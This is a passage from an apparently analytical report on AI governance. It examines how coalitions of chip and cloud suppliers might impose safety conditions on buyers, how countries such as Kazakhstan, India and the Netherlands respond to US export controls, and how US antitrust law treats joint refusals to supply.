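Governments can impose a stronger penalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to outsiders. If necessary, members could also stop renting compute to outsiders or selling them access to models. Chips are easier to withhold than algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of RSA encryption,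 which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Withholding chips works best against countries that only buy them. A country that makes something the group's members need can withhold it in return. If the United States cut the Netherlands off from American technology, it would endanger the supply of ASML's machines. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would apply American law to machines from allies that don't match its restrictions, relies on a similar threat to cut allies off. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that Dutch and Japanese politics don't favour closer cooperation with the United States, especially on rules enforced by cutting off American technology.

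### Some suppliers pay much more than others

Suppliers of chipmaking machines face very uneven costs, unlike the suppliers in the example, who all pay the same. According to CSIS, ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16% in the United States. Many Japanese companies also rely on Chinese customers. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes worries in Tokyo that following the United States would provoke Beijing and hurt those companies. Allen and Goldston report that Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened governments that were considering joining the American controls.

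The United States has also been an inconsistent partner. Park argues that disputes in the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China made American policy less credible. An ally has less reason to stop selling machines to China if an American company may keep selling chips there.

Uneven costs can break up a group even when its members would gain on average. Suppose three suppliers pay 9, 9 and 13 for the audit, and each gets a benefit of 12. Two of them gain 3 and the third loses 1, so the third leaves. The benefit to each of the other two then falls to 8, which is less than the 9 they each pay, so they give up too. All three would have come out ahead if the first two had each paid the third supplier 1.

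Park similarly argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its allies bear. Nordhaus sees a danger in such payments because members can keep renegotiating who gets what. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110 to switch sides.

Legal limits are a weaker explanation for the allies' reluctance. Allen and Goldston find that allies can generally introduce some controls beyond lists like the Wassenaar Arrangement's, and the Netherlands and Japan both did so in 2023. CSIS, however, states that these two countries cannot control goods on their own unless the goods are already on the Wassenaar list. They may need new laws for some goods, but their willingness to act matters too.

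### Size, repetition and doubt

Suppliers also differ in size. One supplier's audit gives the ten suppliers a combined benefit of 40. If they shared it in proportion to revenue, Amazon, with 26% of the cloud market, would get 10.4 and might impose the audit alone. But its costs would probably be higher too, since it has more customers to lose. Unequal size doesn't necessarily make a group better. In Grabisch and colleagues' model of unequal countries, a large group forms only if it includes countries that contribute little.

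Real suppliers also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can later punish a member that leaves. This helps most in small groups. Nordhaus argues that members of a large group are reluctant to punish because dropping the agreement also hurts them. Barrett modeled repeated dealings in his 1994 paper and still found that agreements among many countries could achieve little.

Harstad is more optimistic in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. He notes that environmental agreements have 25 members on average, far more than the simple theory predicts. In his explanation, countries agree on emissions but not on investment in clean technology. If one country stays out, the rest sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Meanwhile, they invest less, because a country with more clean technology will have to promise larger cuts in the next round. This also hurts the absent country,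 which gives it a reason to join at the start.

A supplier group could copy part of this by renewing its rules every year or two and making them stricter only when enough suppliers sign. It could also charge members for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can make the stable group larger. In the ten-supplier example, a deposit of more than 6, which a member loses if it leaves, would keep all ten in the group once they had joined, but it wouldn't persuade them to join.

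The benefit of 4 is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has measured how many accidents an audit of large compute customers would prevent. If the true figure is 2, a group needs five members to break even. If it is below 1, even a group of all ten would lose money. Suppliers who disagree about the benefit will also disagree about how many members a group needs, and each can wait to see whether the others manage without it.

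### When members keep others out

In the model, a group has no reason to turn a supplier away, because each new member is worth another 4 to every existing one. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) offers one. When more people join a swimming club, each pays less for the pool, but eventually the pool gets crowded. Members stop admitting people when the added crowding outweighs the savings. In the ten-supplier example, members would refuse a willing applicant if admitting it harmed each of them by more than 4.

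One form of crowding in a supplier group is the loss of secrecy, because each extra government adds officials who know the terms and might leak them. The terms of the 2023 understanding were secret, and CSIS describes many of the Dutch and Japanese steps as discreet. Members can also worry about how a new member would vote later, as in the dispute over admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Cloud companies might also have a commercial motive to exclude a small rival, since denying it the group's label could benefit members if careful customers prefer audited suppliers.

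Nordhaus, drawing on club theory, gives four requirements for a successful club. Members must have something to share, each must gain from taking part, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave. Exclusion is hard for suppliers that set a joint safety condition, because non-members also benefit when there are fewer accidents.

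A supplier group could share a list of refused buyers only with its members, and other suppliers might join to see it. But keeping the list from outsiders would make the condition less effective, because a reckless customer would then go to a supplier that did not know about the refusal.

### Would more members weaken the rules?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group should start with its most committed members and admit others later. Gilligan's 2004 paper *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* explains their argument with 11 countries ranked from most to least cooperative. The members vote on one policy for everyone, so the policy is the one the middle member prefers. That is the sixth country if all 11 join but the third if only the first five do, so the smaller group sets a stricter policy.

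The ten cloud suppliers would face the same problem if they voted by majority on when to require an audit. Suppose the strictest wants an audit above 1,000 chips, the next above 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. The three strictest would settle on 2,000, while all ten would settle somewhere between 5,000 and 6,000. If every member had a veto, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the three would have to accept about 3,000 and the ten about 10,000.

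Gilligan replies that the trade-off appears only when all members must adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both let countries emit different amounts. In his model, members bargain over a separate policy for each country. A reluctant country can then join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's, so the group gains nothing by excluding it and loses its contribution.

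This reply works less well for conditions on buyers. Emission cuts add up, so a small cut in one country still helps. But if one cloud supplier has an easier audit than the rest, a reckless customer can rent everything it needs there. Members would therefore need much the same audit, but other terms could differ. Small suppliers could, for example, pay less towards the inspectors or have longer to prepare. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) similarly argues that an agreement's depth has several dimensions and that the supposed dilemma is too simple.

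The evidence for the trade-off is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) reports that the few studies comparing agreements at their founding found little sign of it. The paper's own study follows two trade bodies over time, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Each increased trade between its members most when it had the fewest members, and the effect later became too small to detect statistically.

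Bearce and colleagues attribute poor compliance with GATT rulings to the consensus rule, which let any member block a ruling, including the country that had lost the case. Only about two-fifths of rulings in favour of the complaining country led to full compliance. The GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, made rulings much harder to block, but a single member could still stop the appointment of appeal judges. By December 2019, repeated American vetoes had left the appeal court with one judge, and it needed three to hear a case.

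Growth in membership may not fully explain the decline. Bearce and colleagues note that tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so GATT's first members could make easy cuts that later members could not repeat. They also attribute the decline more to members' vetoes than to the number of members. A group that decided by majority could grow without giving each new member the power to block decisions, though governments seldom accept majority votes on their exports.

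*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models the trade-off over time. In the model, countries choose between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. If members cooperate only partially, a group that starts small can still become large.

### Groups that did grow

Several groups became much larger than three. The table compares what their members gave up with what outsiders lost by staying out.

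| Group | Members | What each member gives up | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 7, then about 26 within a year | Almost nothing binding | Possible partnerships and investment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7, then 48 | Apparently few sales | A vote on the rules |
| GATT, then the World Trade Organization | 23, then about 100 by 1995 | Some protection for home industries | Easier access to members' markets |
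| Montreal Protocol | 29 countries and the European Community, then nearly every country | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Trade in those chemicals with members |
| 2023 understanding | 3 | Sales of advanced machines to China | Nothing under the agreement itself |

Pax Silica has grown the fastest of these groups and requires the least of its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires more, but its members refuse few sales, and many of them are mainly buyers with little export business to lose. Both cases fit the model, in which suppliers join readily if they give up almost nothing by joining.

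GATT and the Montreal Protocol required more of their members and still grew. Both could penalize countries that stayed out. GATT members could keep higher tariffs on goods from non-members, and the Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Nordhaus cites Scott Barrett's review of treaties, which found that very few got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. The successful ones included penalties of this kind.

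These groups also show that a group can start large. Gilligan points out that GATT's 23 founders were about 60% of the world's market economies, and that the Montreal Protocol's first members used 82% of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Nobody kept protectionist countries out of GATT to make its rules stricter. But five groups are a small sample, and some of the growth had little to do with incentives. Many later GATT members were former colonies of existing members and got in almost automatically.

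Members of the 2023 understanding are expected to give up their most valuable sales. The understanding has no penalty of its own, and it still has only three members. Taiwan promised to adopt similar controls as part of a trade deal, so its reward came from outside the understanding.

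## How do excluded buyers, rival companies and other countries respond?

A cloud customer that fails the audit in the ten-supplier example can improve its security and apply again, or ask the three suppliers for an easier audit. If it also rents out chips, it can try to join their group. It can rent from one of the other seven companies, develop its own chips, or retaliate against the three suppliers however it can. Governments and companies have tried all of these in response to American controls on AI.

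Outsiders have complained about different things. Some object to the safeguard itself, for example because an audit is slow or expensive. Others would accept the audit but object to a rule that excludes them whatever they do. Others object to a foreign government having the power to decide, even if it decides in their favour. A quicker audit would satisfy a customer who found the old one too slow, but not a government that doesn't want to take instructions from Washington.

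| Response | Case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Kazakhstan waits for an American licence to get chips | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Bargain | European governments contest the AI Diffusion Framework | Exclusion |
| Bargain | The Netherlands lobbies against the MATCH Act | American power |
| Seek membership | India joins Pax Silica | Exclusion |
| Join a rival group as well | Kazakhstan joins China's AI organisation | Having no say in the rules |
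| Use an outside supplier | American firms switch to Chinese models | Lost access, and price |
| Build a substitute | China develops its own AI chips | Exclusion |
| Retaliate | China investigates Nvidia | Exclusion and American power |

### Complying

Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips. The first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Kazakhstan accepted the wait and now plans a much larger purchase. In June 2026 its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer. The minister says the site will run 100,000 Nvidia chips, with a planned investment of $10 billion. If all were GB300s, they would come to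 more than seven times the standard ceiling the AI Diffusion Framework set for countries like Kazakhstan.

A buyer can comply with suppliers' safety conditions and still resent its position. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI (President of Kazakhstan, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). He also called for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, and for safeguards against malicious use. He did not object to safety rules, but he wanted Kazakhstan to help write them.

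How a buyer sees a condition depends partly on what it replaces. Some buyers might have welcomed the Framework. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, every purchase of advanced chips already needed a licence, and the Framework would have allowed small purchases without one. The same terms would have left countries that had faced no restrictions worse off.

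Compliance would also have cost newcomers more than established companies. The big American cloud companies already had most of the security and monitoring systems the Framework required. A local data-centre company in Malaysia or Indonesia might have had to build them from scratch. It would also have had to pass a review by four US federal departments and show that it was cutting its supply ties with China. Many such companies had bought Chinese network equipment because it was cheaper.

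Even a short delay could have been expensive for these companies, which borrow heavily to build and need customers quickly to repay the loans. CSIS expected many of them to lease their buildings to approved American companies instead of waiting. A condition can therefore help the companies that already meet it, even if nobody designed it to.

### Bargaining over the Framework

The Framework divided the European Union by placing ten of its 27 members in the allied group, which had almost free access to chips, and setting ceilings for the other 17. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, which include Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the three Baltic states. A Polish company would have faced a limit on chip imports that did not apply to a German competitor in the same single market.

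On the day the United States adopted the rule, the European Commission argued in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". In a joint statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Baltic governments warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally.

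The Europeans were complaining about exclusion from the list of trusted countries, and said little about guards, audits and reporting duties. CSIS suggests one reason loyal allies were left off is that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own. A country could in principle meet that test by hiring more customs officers and changing its laws. CSIS recommended clear requirements for moving to a higher tier, with an intermediate tier for countries that had already invested heavily in data centres.

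Lower-tier countries outside Europe had more to lose. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the Chinese company ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. India came next, with about 3,000 megawatts planned. Some Americans replied that few of these countries were ever likely to build leading AI models. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

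American companies objected as well. Fortune (2025) reported an unusually blunt post by Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, who called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He also argued that the government had wisely stayed out of the design and sale of mainstream computers for decades. Nvidia was objecting to the government's power over its sales, although it also had an obvious commercial interest in selling more chips. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have put it over the Framework's limit, which allowed a company to place no more than 7% of its compute in any one lower-tier country.

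With a week left in the Biden administration, both the Commission and Nvidia were also looking to the next one. The Commission said it looked forward to working with the new administration, and Nvidia praised Trump's first term. CSIS thought Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it. But officials stopped enforcing it in May 2025, so Europe did not need to persuade them.

### The Netherlands signs and objects

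In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to join Pax Silica and to lobby against the MATCH Act, which could extend American law to allies' chipmaking machines.

The bill's main effect on the Netherlands would be to limit ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The servicing limit would affect machines that Chinese factories already own. Tension was high because a week earlier the US Commerce Secretary had told ASML that one of its most advanced machines might have ended up in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there.

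TaiwanPlus' *Netherlands Pushes Back on US China Chip Curbs* reported Sjoerdsma's warning that the bill could give the United States control over Dutch national security decisions. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's sales to China and could restrict them further under its own law. ASML's Chinese revenue also gives the government a commercial reason to resist the bill, so sovereignty may not be its only concern.

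Joining Pax Silica required no payment, and the minister expected it to help Dutch trade, but it did not settle the dispute. A government can join a group to gain influence over its strongest member while still opposing that member's laws.

### India gets in

India went from restricted buyer to partner in just over a year. In January 2025 the Framework put it in the lower tier. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica without India, and Indian commentators worried that the country had missed a chance to help shape the chip supply chain. The American ambassador announced in January 2026 that India would be invited, and it signed on the last day of its own AI summit (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). In November it also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

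India does not seem to have accepted any AI safeguard in return. Bhandari attributes the change mainly to American concern about Chinese competition. The United States wanted partners to buy American AI technology, and its chance to offer an alternative was shrinking as countries such as the United Arab Emirates worked with China. If Bhandari is right, India's best argument for admission was that it could buy elsewhere.

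Joining Pax Silica removed the insult of being left out, but it is less clear that it reduced India's dependence on US technology. India still gets most of its advanced processing power from Nvidia and Google chips, and Pax Silica members promise only to try to give one another access. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging, and urges Washington to guarantee that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology once India has adopted it.

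Dutch and EU officials attended the launch of Pax Silica, but neither the Netherlands nor the EU signed at first. Science|Business could not establish whether Washington had excluded them or they had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, spoke of "philosophical differences" over how to approach AI. Julia Hess of the think tank Interface thought the United States was pressing the EU to relax its regulation in order to qualify. If she was right, joining required fewer rules on AI, which is the opposite of a safety condition. The EU joined in June 2026. Canada, Taiwan and Estonia take part as observers, which gives them some contact with the group without the commitment of signing.

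### Kazakhstan joins both sides

China offers governments another group to join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. It aims to develop common approaches to AI governance, help poorer countries catch up and promote safe development.

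Kazakhstan signed up to WAICO, the Chinese organisation, three weeks after it joined Pax Silica. Its AI minister said Pax Silica would bring investment and technology transfer (Qazinform, *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*), and that WAICO offered a chance to help shape international AI rules (The Astana Times, *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, 2026). The two memberships don't formally conflict, since Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains and WAICO about standards and training.

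American officials saw a conflict anyway. In August, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. Officials wrote that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations, and warned that countries that joined both would lose their place. They did not name China.

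The draft had no date, and the State Department would not comment on it. It had not been sent by 7 September, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), a report by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Russian-language Central Asian service. Washington does not appear to have sent it since. Paul Kapur, the senior State Department official for the region, reportedly raised the matter in person when he visited Kazakhstan in late August, expressing concern about its membership of two "mutually exclusive" groups. Kazakhstan's response is not public.

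China's embassy in Washington said such pressure would "serve no one's interests", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the draft and kept working with China. Four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Tokayev then told China's state news agency that countries should have fair access to technology and that his views were close to Beijing's. On 22 October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Astana Times also lists Qatar, another Pax Silica member, as a WAICO founder, but Reuters and RUSI do not count it.

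Expulsion from Pax Silica would do Kazakhstan little harm by itself, because the group promises so little. The Americans' main leverage is over Nvidia chips, which they can refuse to license whether or not Kazakhstan is a member. But Kazakhstan has minerals that Washington wants, which makes it awkward to punish, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant who follows the region, told Azattyq Asia that the pressure could easily backfire.

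Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but Kazakhstan did not. This is weak evidence of punishment, since most Pax Silica members, including Germany and the Netherlands, did not sign either.

### Buying from someone else

Neighbouring Uzbekistan has joined only the Chinese organisation, but Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in August that it would like access to both American and Chinese technology, according to Eurasianet. He said American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while Chinese open-source models were much cheaper.

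Customers can switch models much faster than they can switch chips. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order lasted about 18 days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. During that time, the American startup Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

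AI Central also reports a broader shift to Chinese models among American firms on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models handled about 11% of these firms' usage there before February. Their weekly share later exceeded 30% and peaked at 46%. The order can't explain the whole increase, because the comparison starts four months before it. The Chinese models also cost 60–90% less than the best American ones, which gave firms a reason to switch regardless of the order. The suspension probably gave some customers a further reason to try them, and those who find that they work may not come back.

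The alternative has also improved. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

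If the lag in that second estimate holds, someone who couldn't get access to a new, restricted model like Claude Mythos in April could download one with similar hacking ability by about October or November. A delay of about six months is useful if defenders spend it fixing software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but it is short for a condition meant to keep a dangerous ability away from reckless users permanently.

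Open-weight models only partly free users from suppliers, because users still need chips to run them. Some of these models come from American companies. For example, developers built Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models on weights that Meta had published. The Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, so a buyer who switched to Chinese models to avoid American conditions could later face Chinese conditions.

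The price of the alternative also limits how much a supplier group can demand of its customers. Suppose a customer in the ten-supplier example pays $40 million a month for 10,000 chips, and the audit would cost it another $2 million a month. If one of the seven outside suppliers offers the same chips without an audit, the customer will save money by switching as long as that supplier charges less than $42 million. If the only alternative costs twice as much for the same work, the three suppliers could impose safeguards costing up to $40 million a month before the customer left. A customer they have refused to supply will pay even more for the alternative, because its only other choice is to go without.

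### What smaller companies say

Smaller AI companies often depend on having this kind of choice. On 22 July 2026, 179 startups signed a letter asking the White House to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models, AI Central reported. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive shared another letter defending open-weight AI, signed by Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead called for tighter restrictions, arguing that Chinese models could help with biological attacks, cyberattacks and military dominance.

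The split follows commercial interests quite closely. Startups save money by using free models, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs those models, and Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with them. Amodei's warning may still be right, but startups have good reason to be suspicious of a safety rule that would also remove a cheaper competitor to Anthropic.

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competing developers can coordinate on safety. Some smaller technology companies, along with lawmakers and regulators, have questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the biggest companies, according to PYMNTS, citing The Hill. A small developer might be willing to test its models for dangerous abilities but not to follow a test that three larger rivals had written to suit their own products and budgets.

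### Do restrictions speed up substitutes?

China is the main example of a buyer building its own replacements after being refused supply. CSIS describes the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE in 2019 as the shock that started China's large push for technological self-sufficiency. A government that expects foreigners to cut off its supply has a reason to pay for worse domestic goods, and its manufacturers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from abroad.

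Chip shortages can also encourage developers to do more with fewer chips, as CSIS says DeepSeek learned to do. The Framework's exemption for published models would have strengthened this tendency, because developers in lower-tier countries could have avoided its controls on model weights by building on open-weight models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. CSIS also imagined a "third way", in which several lower-tier countries together develop cheaper, less powerful chips for ordinary business use. They could base the designs on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without a licence.

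But there is also good evidence of delay. When CSIS examined the Framework in early 2025, Huawei's best AI chip was roughly a sixth to an eighth as fast as Nvidia's best. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies were due to have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States, most of them more powerful. Only two of the 263 AI models whose hardware was known had used Huawei's chips. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, so its success does not show that a country can do without them.

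Those figures are nearly two years old, and CSIS warned that the gap could narrow. But China's trouble making high-bandwidth memory and its small share of the world's AI compute suggest that the gap is still wide.

Bhandari writes that Chinese companies lack both chips and the machines to make them, so they serve demand at home first and give up markets such as India. China may therefore have few chips to sell to a country that the United States refuses to supply. This is one reason a Chinese model is a much better alternative for Uzbekistan than a Chinese chip.

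The effect probably depends on what suppliers withhold. Refusing to sell finished chips to China protects Huawei from foreign competition, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines leaves Huawei's manufacturers with too few factories to meet demand. The United States and its allies have done both, so the controls can increase Chinese spending on substitutes and still delay those substitutes. Nobody can observe how quickly China would have advanced without the controls.

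Familiar software also discourages customers from switching suppliers. Many developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting code and retraining staff. CSIS argues that buyers will stay as long as complying costs less than switching, other chips remain too inefficient and China's technology develops slowly. Each additional safeguard makes compliance more expensive and gives buyers less reason to stay.

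A condition that buyers can meet should give them less reason to build a substitute than a ban would. The Framework offered lower-tier countries a large allowance and a way to get more, but CSIS still expected the richer ones to start looking for alternatives. Those countries would have known that a later administration could shrink the allowance at any time.

### Retaliating

A country can retaliate by withholding scarce goods of its own. China did this with critical minerals in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. It produced about 270,000 tonnes of rare earths that year, almost 70% of the world total and more than five times American production, according to Azattyq Asia. China was retaliating against tariffs as much as chip controls, but the same minerals are used in AI hardware.

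China has also used its competition law. In December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and reasonable terms, but the United States later barred Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips.

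In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and said it would investigate further. That November, after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce, the White House said China would take steps to end its antitrust and other investigations of American chip companies.

China's investigation put pressure on Nvidia over a US government decision. China's complaint was that Nvidia had stopped supplying its chips, so better safeguards on them would not have resolved it. The US can punish any supplier that sells in both countries for making a sale, and China can punish it for refusing.

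## When does a joint condition break competition law?

If suppliers agree to refuse a customer, with no government order like the one Nvidia obeyed, they may have to defend the agreement under American and European competition law. A wish to prevent accidents can help them in court, but it doesn't by itself make the agreement lawful.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 statute that forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains somebody, so judges apply the statute only to unreasonable restraints. In the ten-supplier example, a judge would first ask whether the three cloud companies had agreed to anything. If they had, the judge would choose how strict a test to use, look for harm to competition and then hear the companies' reasons.

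### Agreement or imitation?

Amazon and Microsoft would not break Section 1 if each independently chose the same audits, because an agreement is the key element of a Section 1 case (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Two US Supreme Court cases about cinemas show when courts will infer an agreement from companies acting alike. In 1954, a cinema in the Baltimore suburbs complained that every major film distributor had refused to give it new releases. It lost because each distributor had its own reason to prefer the larger audiences downtown. In a 1939 case, a manager of Texas cinemas had sent eight distributors a letter that named them all as recipients and asked them to impose the same terms on cheaper cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had the letter, and imposing the terms made little business sense for one acting alone. The Court inferred an agreement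 without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other.

Suppliers might therefore still violate Section 1 if they sign separate contracts with the same auditor. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which the auditor tests each company's models and, if one company's model fails, the others pause too. He finds this easier to defend than a signed pact among the developers, but thinks it would still work like a joint restraint. The three cloud companies would be in a similar position if each hired the auditor on the understanding that the other two would also turn away anyone who failed.

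Most supplier groups would quickly lose an argument that they had no agreement. A written condition, a shared list of refused buyers and a penalty for members who don't comply all make a group more effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

### Which test applies?

Under the per se rule, a court holds an agreement illegal without examining its effects or the reasons for it. This rule covers price-fixing and most agreements among competitors to produce less. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Felstead fears that courts would apply the per se rule to a formal pact among AI developers to pause their work, since the members would be limiting their own output.

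A joint condition on buyers limits whom members can sell to, but not how much they can sell. It may therefore be a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone or to deal only on set terms. Courts used to treat group boycotts very harshly.

The closest old parallel to an AI supplier group is in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). It involved 176 makers of women's clothes who wanted to stop other companies from selling cheap copies of their designs, which no patent or copyright protected. They agreed not to supply shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild had threatened to cut them off.

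The Guild listed cooperating shops on white cards and the others on red cards, and sent both sets to its members. It employed shoppers to look for copied dresses in stores and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those that broke the rules, for example by selling to a shop on a red card. An AI supplier group might want almost all of these measures. The red cards were a shared list of refused buyers, and the fines enforced a strict no-undercut rule.

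The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, had ordered the Guild to stop its boycott, and the Court upheld the order. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished people for breaking them. The members wanted to show that the boycott protected manufacturers, workers, shops and customers, but the Court held that the FTC didn't have to hear that evidence. Even if copying had been unlawful in every state, competitors would have had no right to punish it together.

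The Guild had a worse purpose than a safety audit would, because it set out to destroy a competing kind of business. It also limited the discounts its members could offer. In the next case, the stated purpose was safety.

Radiant Burners, a maker of gas burners, sued the American Gas Association and ten of its members, which included gas companies and rival burner makers. The association tested appliances and put a seal on those that passed. Two gas distributors refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers who bought them couldn't use them. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1957) alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors sat on the committee that decided which appliances passed.

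The lower courts dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), treating the joint refusal to supply gas as the kind of restraint that the per se rule covers. The Court did not decide whether the tests had been unfair. An AI developer needs compute as much as a burner needs gas, and it could make the same complaint if a cloud company with its own AI models helped decide who passed the audit.

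In the 1980s, the U.S. Supreme Court became less willing to condemn group boycotts automatically. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the usual price, but it lost a yearly rebate worth about $10,000. The Court held in 1985 that the per se rule did not apply automatically. For the rule to apply, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or sole control of something that a shop needed to compete.

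The justices also ruled that the missing hearing made no difference. Competition law doesn't require a group like this to give its members a fair procedure, and providing one would not have excused a boycott that was unlawful per se.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule again in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The Court wrote that the rule had generally covered firms with market power that boycotted customers or suppliers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. A joint safety audit doesn't fit that description, because the three cloud companies wouldn't object if a customer also rented chips elsewhere. A court would therefore probably judge a plain audit requirement under the rule of reason.

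The per se rule could still apply if the group refused any customer that also rents from an outside supplier, much as the Guild refused shops that stocked copies. It could also apply if the group asked Nvidia to withhold chips from cloud companies that don't join. That would be riskier than the audit itself because the members would be using a supplier to hurt their rivals. A third danger comes from companies that both rent out compute and develop AI. If Google helped to refuse compute to a developer that competes with Google DeepMind, the developer could argue that safety was an excuse for getting rid of a rival.

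### What harm does a court look for?

In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The members of the group must then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The dentists' case shows that little proof of harm may be enough. Dental insurers in Indiana wanted patients' x-rays so they could check whether a cheaper treatment would do. A group of dentists agreed not to send them. The group had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there couldn't get x-rays with claim forms and had to use more expensive methods, such as visiting the dentist's office.

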